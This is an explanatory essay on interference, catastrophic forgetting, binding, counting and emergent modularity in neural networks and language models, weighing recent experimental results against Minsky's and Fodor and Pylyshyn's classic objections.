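In the mixed networks, progress on one kind of data sometimes stalled for thousands of steps while another improved, as if the network could learn only one at a time. Larger networks had fewer of these stalls, but their training was less stable, with more sudden jumps in the size of the gradient. According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on images and text in 2025 and found little difference between divided and undivided designs at large sizes. At smaller sizes, the undivided designs, which combined both kinds of data from the start, did better.

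Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured interference between gradients in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and inserted examples of an invented task. In one such task, 100 arbitrary tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to learn to compare any two of them. Ordinary text contains no information about this order, so any alignment between its gradient and the task's gradient is accidental, and they counted it as interference whether it helped or harmed. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction, the average alignment in the neurons most involved in the task was 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights, though it varied widely between batches of examples. In a model with a billion weights, the average was below 0.0001.

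Their explanation starts from a simpler network that learns a mixture of tasks, each made up of features of decreasing importance. If the network has room for N features, it does best by keeping the N with the highest scores, where a feature's score is its importance times the frequency of its task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first five features of the common task score 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038, and the first feature of the rare task scores 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's main feature.

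Small networks learn a little each time the rare task comes up, but the common tasks still produce large gradients that soon overwrite what was learned. In a larger network, the common tasks are already well learned, so their gradients are weak and the new knowledge survives until the next example of the rare task. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by varying the gaps between examples while keeping the total number constant. The model did worse when the examples came in large, widely spaced groups. A rare task is learned partly in sequence even when all the tasks are in the training data from the start, because long stretches of other material separate its examples.

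For a fixed set of tasks learned together, Minsky's prediction has turned out to be wrong, since interference mostly decreases as networks grow. He was right that small networks suffer from interference, but adding more weights of the same kind fixed this without anyone having to assign weights to particular tasks. The larger network may still separate the tasks internally, and so supply some of the insulation itself. *Why Larger Models Learn More* shows only that the gradients stopped overlapping in the neurons it examined, and for only one of its two invented tasks.

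### Larger networks that learn tasks in sequence

When tasks come one after another, size helps less reliably. The most encouraging result comes from Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They took networks that had already learned to classify about 14 million images (pretraining) and trained them to tell apart five kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, and then another five, such as dogs and ships. While learning the second set, a network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on the first, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. In the larger networks, the patterns representing different kinds of object also overlapped less.

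Without pretraining, larger networks showed no clear advantage. In 2022, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* that increasing width, the number of units in each layer, reduced forgetting by a surprisingly large amount. Wenger and colleagues replied in 2023 that this benefit disappears if the networks train longer.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the disagreement. Under the usual way of setting initial weights and step sizes, the hidden units of a wider network change less during training. In the extreme case, called lazy learning, they hardly change at all, and the network learns a task by combining the features it started with. Such a network forgets little because its hidden units stay much as they were for the first task. When Graldi and colleagues used a setup that lets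 hidden units keep learning new features at any width, widening the network did not reduce forgetting. In a test on images, the best overall performance came with a small amount of feature learning, enough to learn each new task without losing the old ones.

Width alone can reduce forgetting by making the hidden units change less, though this is a rather crude way to protect earlier learning. Large pretrained networks may protect it better, since they already have features that suit many tasks and so need to change less. That would explain why Ramasesh and colleagues found that size helped only after pretraining.

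Interference also depends on how much spare capacity a network has. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 6 million weights on English text and then taught it Spanish. After 20 tokens of English per weight, the model could improve its Spanish without losing its English. A language model can store only about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so after 17,000 tokens per weight it was nearly full, and every gain in Spanish came with some loss of English. Among models that performed equally well before the second stage of training, larger ones forgot less.

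Mixing in old material made a bigger difference than size. Marek and colleagues trained a small model on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after another, and it completely lost each skill as it learned the next. When it generated its own examples of the earlier tasks and trained on them alongside the new one, it forgot nothing. The theory of complementary learning systems gives the hippocampus a similar role, but here the slow network generates the old examples itself and needs no second memory.

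Studies of larger language models are less favourable to size. They look at fine-tuning, in which a developer gives a finished model further training on a narrower set of examples:

- In *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models started out with better general abilities, but reaching high accuracy on science questions cost them a substantial part of their earlier abilities at every size.
- *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities, though smaller models lost more of their skill at citing sources.
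- *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that a model with 14 billion weights still forgets catastrophically under some training settings. With suitable settings it learned the new task about as well and forgot little or nothing.
- *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study in which forgetting in language models became more severe with size, as Minsky would have expected.

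By contrast, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that larger robot controllers trained from scratch forgot less than the smallest one. On a score where positive values mean forgetting, the smallest controller scored 0.11, and one with a much larger vision part scored 0.03. A controller with a larger language part and a medium-sized vision part scored slightly below zero, so training on later tasks improved its performance on earlier ones.

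The training method may account for some of these differences, as it did in Bullinaria's simulations. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds that gradients from different tasks interfere much more when a model learns to imitate answers written by others than when it learns from scores on its own answers. Answers written by others can be unfamiliar to the model, and learning to imitate unfamiliar answers requires larger changes to its weights.

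A model that fails an old task may still have most of the knowledge it needs. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), small models learned sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then trained on sequences that left out some of its rules. They soon stopped producing sequences that used the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules lasted through much longer training. Tests of behaviour can therefore overstate how much a network has lost. For someone who relies on the model, though, the skill is still lost in practice, and insulation was supposed to protect skills as well as the knowledge behind them.

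Earlier learning can also interfere with later learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image classifiers on pictures with random labels, then with the correct labels. Narrow networks never fully recovered, even though they were large enough to learn the correct labels when trained on them from the start. Wide networks recovered almost completely and relied less on the units that had been most active during the first stage.

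Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion weights, and increased the amount of data along with the size. The first half of the training was on computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half was mostly on English. At all three sizes, these models ended up worse at English than models that had started with English. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the models that started with English saw it in both halves, although Harwani and Zheng judged that one half was largely enough. The results suggest that a larger network loses its advantage if its developers also give it more to learn, as AI companies usually do. Minsky's prediction is most plausible in that case, but even there the interference persisted with size without clearly increasing.

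When tasks arrive in sequence, the evidence supports Minsky's concern about interference more than his prediction about size. Larger networks often forget less, and few results show them forgetting more, but size alone does not prevent forgetting. The most reliable protection so far is to keep training on the old tasks, so that the network learns old and new tasks together. A network that has to keep learning for years would need stored examples from old tasks, a way to regenerate them, or some weights that new training does not change.

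### Performing several tasks at once

A network that has learned two tasks perfectly may still be unable to perform them at the same time. Suppose it can name the colour of a printed word and read the word aloud, using some of the same hidden units for both. If it attempts both at once, each task's signals will disturb the other's, and improving either skill alone won't prevent this. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* analyses such networks as graphs in which tasks overlap if they share units. Even modest sharing strictly limits how many tasks the network can perform together without crosstalk, and the effects can stay the same however large the network is. Adding units removes the limit only if the tasks stop sharing units, and training on one task at a time does little to separate them.

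## Can a network without built-in divisions reason in steps and keep objects apart?

A network that cannot do two tasks at once may still be able to do them one after the other if something stores the result of the first while it works on the second. Some single tasks also call for steps, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons* that a machine cannot do this task if it only adds up evidence from small patches of the picture.

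### The connectedness theorem

The machine examines a black-and-white figure X with a set of detectors. Each detector φ gives 1 if it finds its own pattern and 0 if it does not. The machine answers "connected" when the weighted total exceeds a threshold:

Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ

The designer fixes the detectors, and training adjusts only the weights α and the threshold θ. A perceptron is diameter-limited if each detector depends only on points within some fixed distance of each other. Without this restriction there would be no limits to prove, since a single detector could take the whole picture as input and compute the answer by itself.

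Now take three horizontal bars, one above another, that are several times longer than this distance. At each end, a short upright joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. This gives four figures:

| Left upright joins the middle bar to | Right upright joins the middle bar to | Figure | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top | the top | two pieces | S |
| the bottom | the top | one piece | S + a |
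| the top | the bottom | one piece | S + b |
| the bottom | the bottom | two pieces | S + a + b |

Moving the left upright changes the total by some amount a, which is the same whatever the right end looks like because no detector covers both ends. Moving the right upright likewise adds b. Classifying the first three figures correctly requires S ≤ θ, S + a > θ and S + b > θ. The first two conditions mean that a is positive, so S + a + b is larger than S + b, which is already above the threshold. Any weights that classify the first three figures correctly will therefore misclassify the fourth as connected.

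The theorem applies to one layer of weighted evidence, not to deep networks. An extra layer is enough for these four figures, because the network only has to report whether the two uprights point in different directions, the same task as in Papert's two-input example. Minsky complained in 1990 that reviewers had used this limit to dismiss the book's results about recognizing a pattern inside a larger scene. He thought most of those theorems were quite general, but he left it to his critics to extend the proofs.

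Limiting how many points each detector examines, rather than how far apart they are, leads to a similar result. Detectors that examine three points each are enough to test whether a figure is convex, because any figure that isn't convex has a point outside it that lies between two points inside it. But some detectors would have to examine many hundreds of points to test whether a figure is connected on a grid of 100 by 100 squares.

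A person can solve the problem in local steps. They mark any black square, then mark every black square that touches a marked one, and repeat until a round adds no new marks. If any black square is still unmarked, the figure is in more than one piece. This method works for a figure of any size, but it needs memory to store the marks. A network that used one layer for each round of marking would run out of layers on a long enough figure.

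### What a network needs to remember

Minsky thought this need for memory was general. He wrote in 1990 that uniform networks "lack the architecture needed to maintain adequate short-term memories". He expected them to have trouble with comparison as well as recursion and search. To find the difference between two patterns, a network has to store the first while it processes the second, and the more alike they are, the more units they will compete for. For the same reason, he predicted that networks would be very hard to train to count the objects in a picture.

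Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made an objection that overlaps with Minsky's but has a different target. Any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas a tourist who had memorized a phrase book might know only one of the two. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of native speakers' understanding systematicity and argued that thought has it too. They were willing to bet that animals' thought does as well, since it would be strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

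Their explanation was that the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, arranged according to a kind of grammar. A simple network has trouble with this. If it represents the first thought by activating units for John, loving and the girl, the second thought activates the same units. It could instead have separate units for John as the lover and John as the beloved, but nothing would relate the two units, and a network could have one without the other.

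Minsky wanted memory and barriers, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted representations with a grammar. A system could meet one demand without meeting the other. For example, it could represent one sentence perfectly but have nowhere to store a second. Fodor and Pylyshyn came closest to Minsky's objection in another argument, about memory. We can give a classical computer more memory without changing its program, but they wrote that adding memory to a network means adding units, which changes the connections and therefore the machine itself.

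### Smolensky's reply

Smolensky answered the argument from systematicity in 1990 with a method that uses the same arithmetic as the rose and steak memory. It gives each role in the sentence a pattern of its own, multiplies the pattern for each person by the pattern for that person's role, and adds the products:

T = John · loverᵀ + girl · belovedᵀ

Suppose a network represents John as (1, 2), the girl as (3, 1), the role of lover as (1, 1) and the role of beloved as (1, −1). "John loves the girl" then gives four units the activities 4, −2, 3 and 1, while "the girl loves John" gives them 4, 2, 3 and −1. To recover the lover, the network multiplies the stored pattern by the lover role and halves the result. For the first sentence this gives ((4 − 2)/2, (3 + 1)/2) = (1, 2), which represents John. For the second it gives (3, 1), which represents the girl. The same four units can represent either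 sentence, and the network can recover the parts of both, even though no unit stands for John alone.

The method has drawbacks. The patterns for the roles must not overlap, or the answers will contain crosstalk, and the number of units needed is the size of one pattern times the size of the other. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that a theory of the mind has to explain why minds must be systematic, not just show that a network can be. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's method among several proposed answers and concludes that it had generally been unclear whether they met the challenge.

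### Attention and written-out reasoning

Later networks got a working memory from two inventions. The first is attention, the central operation of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer represents each token of a text by a list of numbers. From these lists it computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. It scores each key by its dot product with the query. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, with a score s getting a weight proportional to eˢ, and uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values.

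Suppose a text reads "The square is red and the circle is blue" and then asks for the colour of the circle. If the query scores 3 against the key for "blue" and 0 against the key for "red", "blue" gets a share of about 95% and "red" about 5%, so the answer is almost entirely "blue". The weights that compute queries and keys are the same for every text, but the shares depend on the text. Attention therefore works like a set of temporary connections, much as the mapping units in Hinton's letter recognizer opened one set of connections and left the others closed.

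The second invention is written-out reasoning, or chain of thought. A language model produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write down intermediate results and use them later. To add 478 and 356, it can write that 8 and 6 make 14, put down 4 and carry 1, and then move to the next column. Each step needs only two digits and the carry. Researchers first prompted models to reason this way, with promising but limited gains, and then used reinforcement learning to train them to do it more effectively (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026, *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*).

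This removes the in-principle obstacle that Fodor and Pylyshyn saw, because the text can grow without any change to the weights, up to the longest input the model accepts, much as a computer can get more memory without a new program. Writing the steps down also supplies some of Minsky's insulation. What the model has written stays unchanged while it works on the next step, whereas activity in a hidden unit disappears when the next signal arrives.

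### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a demanding test of reasoning in steps. A long proof depends on many intermediate results, and anyone searching for one may have to abandon a route and return to an earlier point without losing what they have learned. Minsky called this kind of search "thinking" and said that networks without memory could not do it.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used to derive many results about how hard other problems are. The hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true, takes exponential time. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes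 in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On November 23, both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the 1970s. Both proofs also have Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

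These results show that systems built around trained networks can reason in many steps. Whether they refute Minsky depends on the claim. He wrote that enough short-term memory might easily fix the problem with recursion, so he would have predicted the success of a network with such a memory. But he also expected the network to need other systems. He suggested adding systems that learn and carry out scripts for controlling a search, and he wanted some networks to supervise others. In a reasoning model, the same weights that produce each step also determine what to write down, when to go back and when to stop. The model's memory is a plain list of tokens, and it learned to control its reasoning through training.

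The complete system is still less uniform than the network. It includes a record outside the network and, for the results with Lean versions, a checker that shares no weights with it. Lean is a module in Fodor's strict sense because it accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules and has no access to how probable the model finds the conclusion. A mistake in the model's reasoning cannot spread to the checker. But Lean does not find the proofs, and a defender of uniform networks can fairly point out that the network did the difficult part.

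### Keeping each object's features together

Text arrives already divided into tokens, but a picture is not already divided into objects. A scene with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a blue square and a red circle. To tell the two scenes apart, a network has to keep each object's features together. Researchers call this the binding problem. It also arises in language, as in the two sentences about John and the girl.

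Minsky drew attention to the problem of keeping objects apart in 1990. A network can recognize an isolated object by adding up evidence from its features, but in a scene with several objects this fails unless the network assigns each feature to the right object. He proposed protecting each recognizer from the features of other objects, perhaps by having the recognizers compete for each feature and block the others from using it.

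Language models keep objects apart in a different way. Suppose a text mentions that Anna lives in Paris and Ben lives in Rome. The model adds one pattern of numbers to its representations of "Anna" and "Paris", and another to those of "Ben" and "Rome". These patterns, called binding IDs, mark what belongs together and carry no information about people or cities. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt discovered them in 2023. Researchers can make a model mix up the pairs in a predictable way by altering these patterns. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), Assouel, Campbell and Webb looked for something similar in Qwen2-VL, a model with about 7 billion weights that processes both images and text.

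Assouel and colleagues gave the model an image of several objects and a caption that described all but one. In the middle layers, some attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) computed the position of the missing object. Heads in later layers then used this position to retrieve the object's colour and shape. When the researchers swapped the position labels of two objects, the model output the colour of the wrong one. The swap was between 93% and 99% effective. They also traced the model's ordinary binding errors to failures of these labels.

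This may lend some support to Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, because a label that is independent of what it labels is much like a variable in a program. They had accepted that a network might implement a classical system. But nobody designed these labels, and they appeared in a network with no built-in division between objects and properties. Tests with more objects also show that the labels are less reliable than variables in a program.

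### Counting what is in a picture

Counting requires a model to find each object, treat it as separate from the others and avoid counting it twice. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) tested models on simple computer-generated images with 10 to 20 target objects. GPT-4o gave the right number for 12% of the 2D images, and prompting designed for counting raised this to 38.8%.

Newer models do better, though very unevenly. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to count black dots on a white background and recorded the largest number up to which each gave exact answers at least 80% of the time. This limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The wide range suggests that the limit depends heavily on how developers build and train a model, and is not a fixed property of networks.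 On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, however, the best model was right only 52% of the time, and the worst 11%.

People find such tasks much easier. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), people counted the objects in 104 short videos exactly right 90.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best models. People also made more mistakes when there were more objects, but their accuracy was at least 74% for every number of objects.

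*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) included a variant of Minsky and Papert's problem, in which models had to count the connected groups in a realistic picture of dots joined by lines. Six leading models each solved at most one of the five examples, while three people averaged 4.7. Across all 17 tasks in the test, which also involved tracing paths and comparing shapes, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, while people scored 96.1%. Newer models have since appeared. Five examples of a task are very few, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

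The theorem cannot explain these failures, because all the models have many layers. A lack of written memory does not explain them either. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the highest setting, the cost per question rose almost a hundredfold, but accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. On tasks that required following a line, models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. Written notes preserve what a model has extracted from a picture, so they help little if it extracted the wrong thing.

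Code helped more, raising the share of questions Claude Fable 5 solved from 3.5% by itself to 50.6% when it could write and run its own image-analysis programs. These programs often failed on realistic textures, for instance by treating a shadowed hedge as part of a path, and the model accepted results that a glance at the picture would have disproved. Adding this separate part therefore also created one of the management problems Minsky had foreseen, because the network has to judge work it can't do itself.

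### Interference between similar objects

Haputhanthri and colleagues looked for the cause of binding errors by asking models to find a target, such as a green T, among similar objects. They first compared two ways a model might represent coloured shapes. A conjunctive code has a separate pattern for every combination, so the patterns for a green T and a green L have nothing in common. A compositional code combines a pattern for the colour with a pattern for the shape. With 15 colours and 15 shapes, a conjunctive code needs 225 patterns, while a compositional code needs only 30 and can also represent new combinations. The similarities between representations inside Qwen2.5-VL matched a compositional code much better than a conjunctive one, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.63 respectively.

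The drawback is that a green L and a red T each share half of the target's features, and the model's attention did go mainly to objects of this kind. The problem grows quickly as such objects are added. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each matching feature adds 3 to an object's attention score, so that the target scores 6, an object with one matching feature scores 3 and the rest score 0. With one half-matching object in the scene, the target gets about 95% of the attention. With 33 of them and 16 others, it gets only 37%, although it still scores higher than any other object. The shared patterns that let a network handle new combinations also cause the interference, as the shared weights did for the rose and the steak.

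People face the same trade-off. When they see a crowded display very briefly, they sometimes combine the colour of one object with the shape of another, and they avoid the error by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to do something similar. Before answering, it had to go through the objects one by one, writing down each one's coordinates and then its colour and shape. A second copy learned to answer directly.

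Both copies trained on images with at most ten objects. On images with 11 to 15, the copy that pointed still counted well, but the other copy's accuracy fell to 0% at the larger numbers. In the search task, both copies trained with one target per image and then had to find combinations of colour and shape that had never been targets. Both did this almost perfectly when there was one target. When there were several, which should have made the task easier, only the copy that pointed still succeeded. The other copy had apparently learned regularities in the training images rather than a way to search. Passing a test of new combinations is therefore weaker evidence of systematicity than it looks, unless the test also changes something else about the scene.

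Pointing also sharply reduced the network's attention to the half-matching objects, and a small set of attention heads moved from one object to the next. This is close to the barrier Minsky had in mind, except that it is temporary and the network learned it without being told where to direct its attention. The gain was smaller on photographs of real scenes, where both copies struggled even with the numbers they had trained on. The method also needs suitable examples for each task, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt it will extend to a broad range of tasks.

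Allowing a model to point without training it to do so is much less effective. Jia and colleagues let their nine models place numbered tags on an image and look at the result before answering. This mostly failed to raise accuracy, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the dots fell from 48% to 18%. Its tags were typically about 25 times as far from the objects as those of Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most precise of the nine. In crowded scenes, the models' most common mistake was to leave objects untagged, and they rarely corrected their tags after seeing them.

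## Do trained networks divide themselves into modules?

The attention heads that learned to move from one object to the next formed a small division of labour that nobody had designed. Larger abilities, such as grammar and arithmetic, might also end up in different parts of a network during training. To test this, researchers look for groups of closely connected units, record which units respond to which task, and switch parts off to see which tasks the network then fails. These methods can give conflicting results for the same network.

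### Groups in the wiring

We can treat a network as a graph in which the units are points and the size of each weight is the strength of a link. A program then sorts the units into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The usual score for such a sorting is the modularity Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004:

Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²)

The sum runs over the groups. For each group c, e_c is the fraction of all link strength that lies inside the group, and a_c is the fraction of all link ends, weighted by strength, that belong to its units. If links were placed without regard to the groups, a fraction of about a_c² would lie inside group c, so Q measures the excess over chance. For example, if two groups each contain 45% of the link strength and the other 10% runs between them, each group has half the link ends, and Q = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4. With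 random links, about 25% would lie inside each group and Q would be about 0.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a related score, the n-cut. For each group, it takes the fraction of the units' link strength that leads outside the group, then adds these fractions and halves the total. A low n-cut means a clear division. It is 0.1 in this example and would be 0.5 with random links.

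A good score proves little by itself, because a program that tries enough groupings will find one that scores well even in a random graph. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) therefore compares each trained network with 50 copies that have the same weights in each layer but in shuffled positions. Even a real cluster may have no particular function. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing a network to develop clustered wiring lowered its accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs did produce specialized groups, with little loss of accuracy.

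### Units that respond and units that matter

Other researchers start from the units' activity. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues compared how much each unit's activity varied during two tasks, A and B:

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

A unit that varies only during A scores 1, and one that varies only during B scores −1. A unit with a variance of 9 during A and 1 during B scores 0.8, so we might call it an A unit.

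But a network may not rely on everything in it that responds to a task. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a display. They found a direction in the networks' activity that predicted the strength of the motion signal fairly well, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

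Ablation tests reliance directly, but someone has to choose what to remove. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used a second round of training to choose. They froze a trained network's weights, gave each weight a switch, and trained only the switches on one task, with a penalty for every weight left on. The weights that stay on form a mask, which is the candidate module for that task. Inverting the mask removes those weights and shows whether the rest of the network can work without them.

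### What an ablation has to show

One of their networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, using separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, instead looked for neurons that are highly active whatever a language model is doing. In Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, they found 126 such neurons, about one in 10,000, and called them keystone neurons. The table shows what happened when each team removed parts of its network.

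| Network and tasks | Part removed | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder: a + b, c + d | None | 100% | 100% |
| | Weights needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| | Weights needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B: general knowledge, mathematics | None | 82% | 94% |
| | 126 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% |
| | 126 random neurons | 82% | 64% |

The two ablations of the adder form a double dissociation, which is good evidence for two modules. Every ability tested fails without the keystone neurons, so they are not a module for mathematics or any other particular ability.

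In the last row, removing random neurons lowered the model's mathematics score by 30 percentage points but didn't affect its general knowledge score. If somebody had picked those neurons as "mathematics neurons", the result would have looked like evidence that they specialize in mathematics. But mathematics may be easier to disrupt than general knowledge, perhaps because a single slip can ruin a long solution. We can rule this out only by finding other neurons whose removal harms general knowledge but not mathematics.

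The keystone neurons also resemble the substance that both the heart and the brain depend on in Minsky's example. When Ji and colleagues turned the outputs of such neurons up or down in a related model, performance fell steeply either way. The same change to randomly chosen neurons affected performance much less.

### Specialized parts, but little reuse

According to Csordás and colleagues, a modular network should use different parts for different functions and the same part whenever it needs the same function. Their networks did the first to some extent. When one network had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than at either end of the network. In image classifiers, they found weights that mattered for only one class of object.

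The networks mostly failed to reuse parts. In the adder, both sums use the same operation on the same range of numbers, yet the network learned addition twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights. Sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the tasks were alike. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a standard network has trouble learning to send different data to one shared part because the same weights have to both move the data and transform it. Similarly, they found that networks trained to translate written commands into sequences of actions had weights specific to particular combinations of commands, although the same rules covered all of them.

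Vision provided a clearer example of specialization. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Katharina Dobs and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognize both faces and objects divided into two subnetworks, one for each.

### Four domains in six language models

The largest study of this kind is by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains because neuroscientists have linked each to a different network in the human brain.

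For every task they wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly and need different answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", for example, while "The key on the table" calls for "is". They then scored each neuron by a method called attribution patching:

score = (activity on first prompt − activity on second prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small rise in the neuron's activity would favour the first answer over the second. If a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.3, it scores 0.45. A neuron that detects the plural but has no influence on the verb has a gradient of zero, so it scores zero.

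Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. The average overlap was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains, which means that two tasks shared about 23% of their top neurons if they were in the same domain and about 6% if they were not. Random lists of this length would share only about 0.1%, so the domains are distinct but far from isolated. A clustering program that was not given the domains sorted the tasks into nearly the same four groups, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

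To confirm that the neurons mattered, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and, while the network performed a second task, replaced their activity with the values from the second task's other prompt. Accuracy on the second task fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 when they were not.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
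|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Han and colleagues also asked one model to explain how heat ages a rubber band. When they switched off its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Switching off its physical reasoning neurons instead led it to write grammatical sentences that were wrong about the physics.

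Tasks in a domain share vocabulary, and seven of the nine physical tasks also share a prompt template, so their neurons might overlap only because their prompts are similar. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of four similarity measures scored only 0.39 against the four domains. Overlap between neurons still depended on domain when they controlled for prompt similarity, though with the best measure the effect was about a third as large as with the weaker ones. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. This could be due to GPT-2's size rather than its inability to do the reasoning tasks, since it is hundreds of times smaller than most of the other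 models.

The size of the drops depends a lot on how the neurons are altered. Values taken from the other prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead gave the neurons their average activity, in a model with 32 billion weights, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The effect was still selective, but the model mostly worked without its most specialized neurons. The divisions are also less clear when more neurons are altered. With the top 5% altered, the same model lost 43 points within a domain and nearly 17 across domains. A few neurons are therefore highly specialized, while many others contribute a little to several domains.

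### Modules that single neurons do not reveal

A network can keep two functions separate even if every neuron takes part in both. Suppose a network uses x to judge colour and y to judge motion, and one neuron's activity is x + y while another's is x − y. Removing either neuron harms both judgments. But the two activities together determine x and y, as in the earlier reply to Minsky's objection to sums, so we can erase x from the network and leave y intact.

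Saha and colleagues looked for modules of this kind at three levels. They first sorted the neurons into groups, then allowed any rotation of the activity pattern, and finally allowed linear transformations that can also stretch and skew it. At each level, they removed the part assigned to each task and calculated a double dissociation index. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops in performance minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. For example, if removing task A's part lowers performance by 60 percentage points on A and 5 on B, and removing task B's part lowers it by 50 on B and 10 on A, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

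They trained networks with 256 units on eleven simple tasks. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to pick the stronger of two stimuli. In networks whose units had outputs that could not be negative, sorting the units was enough to separate these two tasks, with an index of 0.59. In networks whose units had outputs between −1 and 1, the index was 0 when they sorted the units by response and 0.08 when a program searched for a better sorting. A rotation raised the index to 0.37, and a general linear transformation raised it to 0.47. An earlier study by Yang and colleagues looked only at single units and so found no modules in networks of the second type.

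A method this flexible might create the divisions it reports, so Saha and colleagues tested for that. In the networks that judged colour or motion, the index averaged 0.26 with the learned transformation. It was below 0.001 with random transformations that stretched the activity as much as the learned one did, and 0.01 when they shuffled the correct answers before learning the transformation. The method also found little division between pairs of tasks that use the same computation. For example, the index was at most 0.05 for picking the stronger stimulus with and without a delay.

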